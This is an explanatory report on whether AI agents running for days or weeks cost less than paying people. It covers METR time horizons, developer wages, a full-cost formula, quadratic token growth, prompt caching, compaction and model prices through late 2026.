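# What it costs to run AI agents for weeks, compared with paying people

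## What is being compared

AI agents are programs in which a language model works on a task over many steps, writing code, running it, reading the result and continuing from there. Such agents could in principle become able to do month-long tasks and still be too expensive to use, because a long run costs money at every step, may fail at the end, and needs paid people to specify the work and check it. If the total came to more than paying a person for the same work, customers would have little reason to buy long runs, and developers would have less reason to train and deploy agents for them.

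### Tokens, runs and three kinds of length

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers bill by the token. The model reads input tokens, such as instructions, files, error messages and its own earlier work. It writes output tokens, including any reasoning it produces before it acts. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at one step. A run, or attempt, is one continuous try at a task, from the first instruction to the final submission.

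The length of a run can mean the hours a person would need for the same task (human working time), the hours or weeks the run itself lasts (wall-clock time), or the total number of tokens it uses. These measures can differ widely. An agent that waits six hours for a test to finish adds six hours of wall-clock time and almost no tokens, while ten copies working side by side use tokens ten times as fast as one copy without making the run any longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. METR gives no exact run times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup.

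Wages depend on how long people work, while the bill for inference (the computing that produces the model's output) depends on the number of tokens. Wall-clock time mostly determines how long the customer waits. A report that an agent "worked for two weeks" is therefore not enough to work out either the inference bill or the wages for the same task.

A month-long task is a single piece of work that would take a person about 160 working hours. By METR's definition, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be split among many workers. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The difference also affects cost, because failing at one mathematics problem wastes an hour's worth of work, while a failure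 in debugging may waste all the work.

### The time horizon

METR measures what agents can do by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, then among the best models, at about 110 minutes. The time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

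The measurement starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

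P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was a little over an hour.

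Such estimates are not very reliable beyond a working day. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR but declined, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), to take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite behind it had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The result also depended on details that have little to do with long tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the fitted horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper, even though this was a strict improvement. In May 2026 METR added an early measurement of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

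The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the level. Even the growth rate needs careful interpretation, because equal multiples of time are not equally hard to gain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

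METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes both figures from the news site The Information. Two more doublings would raise the task length from 40 hours to 160, a month of work, in a little over seven months. This simple extrapolation rests on a new set of longer tasks whose human times are mostly estimates. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough.

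Ordinary work looks harder for agents than METR's suite, whose tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and mostly scored by a program. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's own data, that agents inside the company complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That would put the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work at a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a wider gap at 80% success, where METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the METR-based horizons from a general capability index, but their direction agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. The gap matters for cost because an agent with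 a shorter horizon fails more often on a given task, and the customer pays for the failures.

### What a person costs

The median US software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. That is about $65 an hour over 2,080 paid hours a year. The Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that benefits such as paid leave, insurance and legally required contributions made up 31.5% of what private employers spent on full-time workers in June 2026, so an hour of work cost about 1.46 times the wage. Applying that multiplier to developers gives the following figures.

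| US software developer | Annual wage | Hourly wage | Hourly cost with benefits | Cost of a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth, upper limit | $82,460 | $40 | $58 | $9,300 |
| Median | $135,980 | $65 | $95 | $15,300 |
| Median at software publishers | $164,550 | $79 | $115 | $18,500 |
| Highest-paid tenth, lower limit | $214,670 | $103 | $151 | $24,100 |

The multiplier is an average over all occupations. It probably overstates benefits for the best-paid developers, since health insurance does not double in price when a salary does, but it leaves out overhead (office space, equipment, recruitment and managers' time). A developer's fully loaded cost, which includes overhead, is higher than the figure in the benefits column by an amount that varies by firm.

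The main analyses of agent costs use round numbers in the upper part of this range. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), takes $120 an hour as the best rate for a human software engineer, a figure he reads off a METR chart of performance against spending. Others use $150. A typical developer at a software publisher costs close to $120 an hour, and one at the 90th percentile costs close to $150. Neither rate is unreasonable for someone who could do METR's longer tasks. If the comparison is instead with the median developer, at $95 an hour, an agent's cost relative to a person's is about 25% higher than it would be using $120, and more than 50% higher than it would be using $150. Ord also defines an "hourly" cost for agents as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. He argues that this hourly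 cost rises as horizons lengthen, which other analyses dispute.

METR's task times introduce their own bias. The people it times start each task with little or no background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take. Someone who already knows the codebase would finish sooner and cost less. Multiplying METR's hours by a senior employee's hourly cost therefore overstates what that employee would cost and makes the agent look cheaper by comparison.

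### The formula

The simplest comparison is the cost ratio: the inference cost of one attempt divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. It is easy to compute and leaves out most of what a customer pays. A fuller account is:

full cost = setup + (inference per attempt + checking per attempt) × expected attempts + damage from undetected errors

Setup is the human time spent specifying the task and preparing the agent's tools and tests. Expected attempts is the average number of runs needed for one success. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, that number is 1/p. Damage is the chance that a faulty result passes the checks, multiplied by what the fault would then cost. The full cost ratio is the full cost divided by the cost of a person doing the task. The agent is cheaper when this ratio is below 1.

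Treating repeated attempts at a task as independent is a strong assumption. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of one half can therefore include tasks that the model would fail however many times it was rerun.

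Take an invented example with round numbers. A task would occupy a $120-an-hour developer for 160 hours, or $19,200. One attempt by an agent costs $2,000 in inference and succeeds half the time, so the customer should expect to pay for two. The developer spends 10 hours on setup and 8 hours checking each attempt, and there is a 5% chance that a $20,000 error slips through:

$1,200 + ($2,000 + $960) × 2 + $1,000 = $8,120

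The cost ratio is about 0.10, so the agent appears to cost about a tenth as much as a person. The full cost ratio is about 0.42, so the agent is still cheaper, but by a factor of less than two and a half. Inference makes up only half of the bill.

The full cost ratio depends on who would otherwise do the work. Suppose a capable contractor in a country with lower wages would do the same 160 hours at $30 an hour, for $4,800. Tokens cost the customer the same as before, so the agent's bill stays at $8,120 and the ratio rises to 1.7. This comparison favors the contractor a little, because it leaves out the time needed to brief the contractor and check the result. Adding 18 hours of the in-house developer's time for that work lowers the ratio to about 1.2, so the contractor is still cheaper. The agent is much cheaper than a scarce specialist at $300 an hour, who would cost $48,000 for the same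 task. If only the specialist is competent to set up and check the agent's work, the agent's bill rises to $12,800, but the ratio is still only 0.27.

So the same agent, at the same token price and success rate, is too expensive for one customer and a bargain for another. People also fail at long tasks, and a strict comparison would include the cost of their failures. METR's task times leave out unsuccessful human attempts, and when ErnestScribbler accounted for them, the agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

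## Counting the tokens in a long run

Estimating the cost of inference starts with counting tokens. In a long agent run, most tokens are input, and most of that input is text the model has already processed many times.

### Why an agent rereads its history

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions, keeps the history of the run. At each step, the harness sends the model its instructions, the task and everything that has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The harness carries out the action and adds both the action and its result to the history. A file that the agent opened at step 5 is therefore part of the input at step 6 and every later step, even if it is no longer relevant.

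Suppose the first step reads c tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history. Step 2 reads c + a, step 3 reads c + 2a, and step n reads c + (n − 1)a. Adding these up gives:

total input = nc + a × n(n − 1)/2

*Green SARC* (2026) proves the same formula. The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second with the square of that number, so doubling the length of a long run roughly quadruples its input tokens. The formula describes agents that resend everything at each step. In 8,902 recorded chats of up to 45 turns, *Green SARC* found slower growth than the formula predicts.

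A run of 10,000 steps would last about two weeks at one step every two minutes. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the run adds 10 million tokens to the history. That rate is plausible, since *EfficientSkill* (2026) reports roughly 700 to 1,400 tokens per step on spreadsheet tasks. If the harness discards nothing, the model reads about 50 billion tokens over the run, and each new token is read about 5,000 times on average. A starting context of 10,000 tokens adds only 0.1 billion to the total.

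No current model could complete the run this way, because the history would reach 10 million tokens. The largest context window among the eight models listed in *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) is 1.05 million tokens. The harness has to shorten the history, usually by compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. If compaction keeps the context near 100,000 tokens, each step reads about that many and the whole run reads about 1 billion. This total is a fiftieth of the earlier one and grows linearly with the number of steps. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the general ratio between the two totals, a(n + 1)/2W, where a is the number of tokens each step adds, n is the number of steps and W is the size at which the harness holds the context. The ratio rises with n, so compaction reduces the total by a larger factor in longer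 runs.

The total also depends on how early the harness compacts the history. If it lets a window of 1 million tokens fill up each time before cutting the history to a short summary, the average context is about 500,000 tokens and the run reads about 5 billion. Growth is still linear, but the total is five times as high as with a context of 100,000.

Wages rise in proportion to the length of a task. If the number of steps also grows in proportion, the ratio of a compacting agent's cost to a person's wages stays roughly the same as tasks get longer. An agent that resends its full history becomes steadily more expensive relative to a person, and beyond some length the person is cheaper.

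### What caching does to the bill

Providers make rereading cheaper through prompt caching. The provider stores the intermediate results of processing a text, then reuses them and charges less if the next request begins with exactly the same text. *The Harness Effect* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the normal input price. Because an agent normally adds text only at the end of its history, the provider charges full price for a token when it first enters the history and the lower price each time the model rereads it.

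The table applies this discount to the 10,000-step example. It counts a cached token as a tenth of a full-price token and excludes output tokens.

| Input bill, in full-price tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Full history kept | 50 billion | 5 billion |
| Context held near 100,000 tokens | 1 billion | about 0.11 billion |

Doubling the run to 20,000 steps would quadruple both figures in the first row and double both in the second row. Caching cuts the bill by about 90%, but it does not change the growth rate.

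InfoQ (2026), in a report on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, says that caching makes inference linear instead of quadratic. This is true of processing new input, since the model processes each token in full only once. But the customer still pays for every reread, and the provider's hardware has to go through the stored results for the whole history each time the model generates a token. Belcak and colleagues found that, on three open-weight models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

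Small changes in the share of input that comes from the cache have a large effect on the input bill. If that share is h, the average price of an input token is (1 − 0.9h) times the full price. This is about 12% of the full price when h is 98% and 19% when h is 90%, so that drop of eight percentage points raises the input bill by about 60%.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saved in more than 500 sessions in which agents searched the web to answer research questions. Caching reduced the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from the instructions, which were 10,000 tokens long and the same at every step. In a run of several weeks, the history is far longer than the instructions, so the saving depends much more on whether the history stays in the cache.

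Caching is easy to get wrong, because changing a single character near the beginning makes everything after it full price again. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agent systems. In 108 cases the defect produced no error and showed up only in the cost, the response time or the usage figures. A typical mistake was to put the current time at the start of the instructions, which made every request begin differently. One system reassembled the instructions at every turn, which raised the cost by about 75%.

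Caches also expire, after between five minutes and 24 hours according to Lumer and colleagues. If the cache expires while an agent waits for a long test to finish, the provider charges full price for the entire history at the next step. With a context of 100,000 tokens, that costs about as much as rereading the history in ten ordinary steps.

### How much agents use in practice

The formula depends on how many steps an agent takes, which nobody can say in advance. The most detailed evidence comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Each model attempted each task four times in the same harness, OpenHands, which carried the full history forward.

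Input made up most of the cost, even with caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached rereads were the largest expense in every phase, from setup to the final checks. Agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code. The paper loosely calls the growth of input "exponential", but a history that gains a roughly constant amount at each step makes total input grow quadratically.

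Token use varied a great deal between runs of the same model on the same task. The paper's abstract reports differences of up to 30 times, which is the most extreme case in the whole dataset. The main text gives a factor of about two, which is the cost of the most expensive of a task's four runs divided by that of the cheapest, averaged over the 500 tasks. A customer can expect the cost of a typical task to vary by about a factor of two, but someone who runs thousands of tasks should also plan for a few runs that cost far more.

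When the researchers ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Agents in the most expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. A high token count is therefore a poor sign of progress, but these results do not show that using more tokens makes an agent fail, since an agent that is stuck will both use more tokens and fail more often.

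In SWE-bench Verified, experts' estimates of how long each task would take a developer were a weak guide to token use. The rank correlation between the two was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. The ratio of agent cost to human cost therefore varies widely from task to task, so an average over many tasks is a much safer basis for a budget than a guess about one.

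The models could not estimate their token use reliably either. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code before predicting how many tokens it would need. The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to underestimate. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, predicting a task's token use cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

All of this concerns short tasks, only three of the 500 being estimated to take a person more than four hours, and the models are now several generations old. A run of several weeks contains many tasks of this size, so some of the variation may average out. But an agent that gets stuck in a long run can keep using tokens for much longer.

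### What compaction saves and loses

Most coding agents compact automatically. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex compacts when the history crosses a threshold somewhat below the limit of the context window. The harness sends the whole history to the model with a request for a summary, and the run continues from that summary. Much recent work tests the effect of compacting earlier.

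*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the cost of running GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, on command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Without compaction, a task cost 55 cents, and cached rereads made up 78% of that. Compacting at 16,000 tokens reduced the cost of rereading from 43 cents to 9. Other costs rose by 6 cents because the agent took extra turns and the model had to process the changed history at full price after each compaction. The total fell by half, and the success rate rose from 50% to 54%, which is within the variation between runs.

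They also tested much longer runs, in which agents had up to 400 steps to speed up programs for graphics processors. Without compaction, nearly all runs of Kimi K2.7, another open-weight model, filled the 256,000-token window and ended early, half of them within about 99 steps. With compaction, the agent could continue, but the cost depended heavily on the compaction method.

| How the harness shortened the history | Average speedup of the programs | Cost per program |
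|---|---|---|
| Keep short excerpts of recent work, discard everything older | 3.58× | $8.32 |
| Summarize older work | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Clear old tool results as they accumulate, then summarize | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| Sliding window: drop the oldest steps | 2.86× | $21.52 |

The method in the first row is the researchers' own, and its advantage over an ordinary summary is small. Making large cuts to the history occasionally costs less than making small cuts often. The sliding window keeps the context within the same limit as the other methods, but it costs more than two and a half times as much as an ordinary summary, because dropping the oldest steps changes the early part of the history and makes the cache useless from that point on.

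Compaction can raise the bill while lowering the token count. Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified, with compaction at 18,000 tokens. For Opus, cached input over the whole benchmark fell from 420 million tokens to 167 million, and the bill fell from $420 to $296. For GPT 5.6 Sol, cached input fell from 100 million tokens to 60 million, but the bill rose from $168 to $189. Half of this model's conversations were no longer than 18,000 tokens even without compaction, so there was little rereading to save, and the summaries and extra steps added output, which is much more expensive than cached input. The paper's estimates of the savings on long tasks are far higher, from 2.2 to 8.8 times, but they depend on providers charging less for short contexts. Retail prices mostly don't depend on context length, so for now much of the benefit goes to the provider.

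Compacting at every step is excessive. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents that rewrote their memory after each action. Their input hardly changed, their output grew 2.3 to 3.5 times, and the cost rose by 20% to 80%. Some agents also kept rechecking results that were still in their memory.

Compaction saves a moderate number of tokens in ordinary use. A coding agent in *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) read about twice as many tokens per run without compaction as with it. The factor was far below 50 because the runs were short, with the context reaching only about 297,000 tokens without compaction and 159,000 with it. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), which tested small models with small windows, found no saving in total tokens, since the agents used the room they gained to continue tasks they would otherwise have abandoned. The cost per solved task fell by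 13%. Being able to continue matters most for a run of several weeks, which would have to stop without compaction.

Compaction loses information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and later has to report the result of a particular toss. A summary of fixed length cannot hold every result, so the agent will eventually fail. Repeated compaction makes this worse because each new summary condenses an earlier one, and Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that when a summary contains most of what the agent needs, the agent may treat it as complete and not go back to the original files.

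Shortening the context can also help, because models find it harder to recall details from a long context, which Anthropic calls "context rot" in its guidance for developers. This may explain why moderate compaction often leaves accuracy unchanged or slightly better. Compacting very early, however, lowers accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 summarize its history at 8,000 tokens, its success rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 59% to 43% and the cost per task rose from 40 to 60 cents.

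The best moment to compact also depends on the work. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to decide when to compact. It might do so between finding the cause of a bug and starting the repair, when it no longer needs most of what it read during the search.

### Keeping text out of the context

A harness can also slow the growth of the history by removing tool output, such as file contents and test logs. Tool output made up 56% of the context in the Terminal-Bench runs that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, and the agent's calls to its tools made up another 28%. When their method compacts the history, it deletes any tool result longer than 500 characters but keeps a short record of the call so that the agent can repeat it. Reading a file again uses more tokens, and repeating a call won't recover the original result if a web page has changed or the agent has edited the file since.

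Memory files are notes that the agent writes outside its context and reads when it needs them. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, mentions a Claude agent that played Pokémon for thousands of steps and used notes to track its goals and the areas it had explored. Writing a note uses output tokens once, and rereading it costs far less than carrying the full history. A complete log that the agent can search would also solve the coin-toss problem. However, the agent will look for a note only if it recognizes that it needs one, and a false note can mislead it for the rest of the run.

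Dividing a task among subagents can greatly reduce the number of input tokens, because input grows with the square of the number of steps. Each subagent starts with an almost empty context, works on one piece of the task, and returns only a short report to the main agent. One agent that takes 1,000 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each reads about 500 million tokens if it keeps everything in its context. Ten subagents that take 100 steps each read about 50 million in total. In practice the saving is smaller, because the main agent has to brief each subagent and several of them may read the same files. The main agent can also miss a detail that a subagent left out of its report. Work in which every step depends on the details of earlier ones, like METR's example of debugging a complex system, is hard to divide this way.

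### The same harness with two models

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these techniques. A manager model with no access to the computer keeps a record of the task and chooses the next piece of work. An executor does that piece in a fresh context, which is discarded after the round. An auditor inspects the result but cannot change it, and only what the auditor confirms enters the record.

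The researchers compared this harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 17 tasks that involved computer games.

| Model | Tokens per task, Claude Code | Tokens per task, LongHorizon-Harness | Average score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.5 million | 11.1 million | 0.68 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 10.7 million | 34.3 million | 0.52 → 0.73 |

The same harness cut Opus's token use by a third and more than tripled Qwen's. Ma and colleagues suggest that Opus, the stronger model, usually passed the auditor's checks after a few rounds, while Qwen had to repeat and repair its work. On a task based on Minesweeper, Qwen's token use rose from 6 million to 97 million. Its score also rose, from 0.04 to 0.59, so some of the extra tokens went to work that Qwen had previously not managed to do at all.

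The sample is only seventeen tasks, and Opus used more tokens with the new harness on four of them. The effect can also vary for the same model. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen used 24% fewer tokens with LongHorizon-Harness than without it and succeeded more often. The token totals also don't show how much of the input came from the cache, so the bill may not change by the same percentage as the token count. A company that wants to know whether a harness saves money has to test it with its own model on its own tasks.

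### When to stop a run

Agents are poor at recognizing when they will fail. In Bai and colleagues' study of eight models on 500 tasks, the models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Code with Qwen kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps.

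The simplest remedy is a fixed limit on steps, time or tokens. LongHorizon-Harness allows the executor 30 minutes per round and ends the run after at most 25 rounds. Such a limit caps spending on hopeless runs, but it also ends some runs that would have succeeded. This probably matters little on short tasks, given that the most expensive runs were no more accurate than the cheaper ones. It can matter more on long tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues let Kimi K2.7 continue from 200 steps to 400, the average speedup of its programs rose from 2.23 times to 3.58 times. If the task has a reliable measure of progress, a rule can avoid this problem by ending the run only after a certain number of steps without improvement, such as a faster program or another passed test. Without such a measure, a person has to look at the work and decide whether to continue.

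## Pricing the tokens, and how prices are moving

To turn a token count into a bill, OpenAI applies separate rates to new input, cached input and output and adds up the results:

inference cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

### What one run costs on four models

The 10,000-step run described earlier, with its context held near 100,000 tokens, reads about 1 billion tokens. If caching works perfectly, 990 million of those come from the cache and 10 million are new. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a reasonable guide to output. The firm ran Anthropic's model on its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, and counted 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. Output was about 1% of input, and the same ratio would give about 10 million output tokens in this run.

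The table uses list prices from early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the only open-weight model of the four.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Run with 99% of input cached | Run with 90% cached |
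|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $678 | $1,380 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $876 | $1,560 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $438 | $780 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $318 | $480 |

Fable and Astra have the same input and output prices, but the run costs 29% more on Astra because its cached input price is twice as high. Kimi's input and output prices are a quarter of Fable's, but the run costs almost half as much on Kimi because the two models charge the same for cached input. Fable's bill is the most sensitive to caching errors, because a token that misses the cache costs 40 times as much as one that hits it. If the cache hit rate drops from 99% to 90%, the bill doubles. Without caching, the run would cost $8,400 on either Fable or Astra.

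These sums are small next to wages. A median US developer, at $95 an hour, costs $678 in about seven hours. But the table's prices are for a single agent, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. A hundred agents that each read as much as this one would cost about $68,000, more than four times the cost of a median developer for a month-long task.

Some charges don't appear in the three basic rates. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store input in the cache for 30 minutes and $20 to store it for 12 hours. The longer storage would add about $100 to this run. Each expiry it prevents saves about $1, so it saves money only if the agent has more than about a hundred long waits. For any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI also doubles the input and cached prices and raises the output price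 by half. Compacting the history before it reaches that length avoids the surcharge.

Discounts for slow service are hard for a single agent to use. OpenAI takes 30% off if the customer agrees to wait up to two hours for an answer, but an agent needs each answer before it can take the next step. A run of 10,000 steps would last more than two years if each step took two hours. The discount better suits work that can be split into independent pieces.

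### Why the newest model can cost more while prices fall

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, though the table assumes they use the same number. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI is comparing its own product, and Fable's results leave out nine tasks. Still, Fable's list prices are no higher than Astra's, so a twentyfold difference in cost must come almost entirely from the number of tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues for this reason that customers should look at cost per task rather than cost per token.

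The fixed-capability price, the lowest price for a given level of performance, is falling quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on another evaluation, LifeVal, at about a seventh of the cost.

A customer who always buys the newest model may see no saving. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) cites a test by Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. The input and output prices were the same for both models, so Fable 5.1 must have used more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model's cost per task rose about tenfold from the previous generation,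 along with a very large gain in quality. TrustList's *Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers at $2 and $10* reports that Google says Gemini 4 Carbon also uses more tokens than its predecessor.

Cost also depends on how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which most models let the customer choose. Willison, a programmer who tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, paid 12 cents for GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing at the "high" setting and 89 cents at "max". GPT-6 Astra's drawing at max had cost 63 cents. The new model was 40% more expensive at that setting, despite its lower token prices, but about half as expensive as the old one at the setting just below max. One drawing per setting is only anecdotal evidence, but for any task, if the price per token falls by 20% and the number of tokens rises by 50%, the cost rises by 20%.

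For month-long tasks, the relevant price at first is that of the newest model, because older, cheaper models can't do the work. The fixed-capability price becomes relevant once other models can do it too.

### How fast the price of a given capability falls

Epoch AI, a research group, made the best-known estimate in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). For several benchmarks, it chose scores that earlier models had reached and tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched each score. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they are the least certain to continue.

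Epoch AI compared prices per token, which overstates the saving when a cheaper model needs more tokens to reach the same score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT avoided this problem in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by estimating what it cost to run each benchmark. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, much slower than the median decline Epoch AI found.

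The choice of estimate greatly changes the forecast. If the price of the $876 GPT-6.2 Astra run fell at the MIT rate, the same performance would cost between $88 and $175 a year later. At Epoch AI's median rate, it would cost $18.

Neither estimate covers runs of days or weeks. Epoch AI's benchmarks use short questions and small programming exercises. The MIT work includes software engineering, which is closer to what agents do, but its tasks are also short. Output is often most of the cost of a short exchange, while the cost of a long run depends heavily on the price of cached input, which can move differently from the output price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. At those prices, the 10,000-step run would have cost $1,590. It costs 45% less on GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI cut the cached price by 60%, though it cut the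 input and output prices by only 20%.

Recent agent benchmark results suggest that the price of agent work is falling at least as fast as the MIT estimate. On one benchmark, the price fell by a factor of three in under three months, which would far exceed the MIT rate if it continued for a year. But OpenAI chose to publicize that benchmark, and a single release is weak evidence of a yearly trend.

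### Where the fall comes from

The MIT researchers tried to separate the causes of the price decline. They looked only at open-weight models, where many companies sell access to the same model and competition keeps profit margins low, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about a factor of 3 per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. By this rough estimate, algorithms account for more of the total decline than either hardware or competition alone.

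Better algorithms can reduce the computing needed for each token or make a model more capable at the same size. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut prices by half or more in September and credited improvements in inference and caching. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that Moonshot gave Kimi K3.1 Pro the same 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) as Kimi K3, but used more computing in the later stages of training. The score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from about 44 to 55, and Moonshot charged about a third less for the new model.

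Smaller models also lower the price, because they need less computation per token. As training improves, small models can do work that once required large ones. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, for about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI's cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, costs a hundredth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, but it's meant for routine jobs such as summarizing documents.

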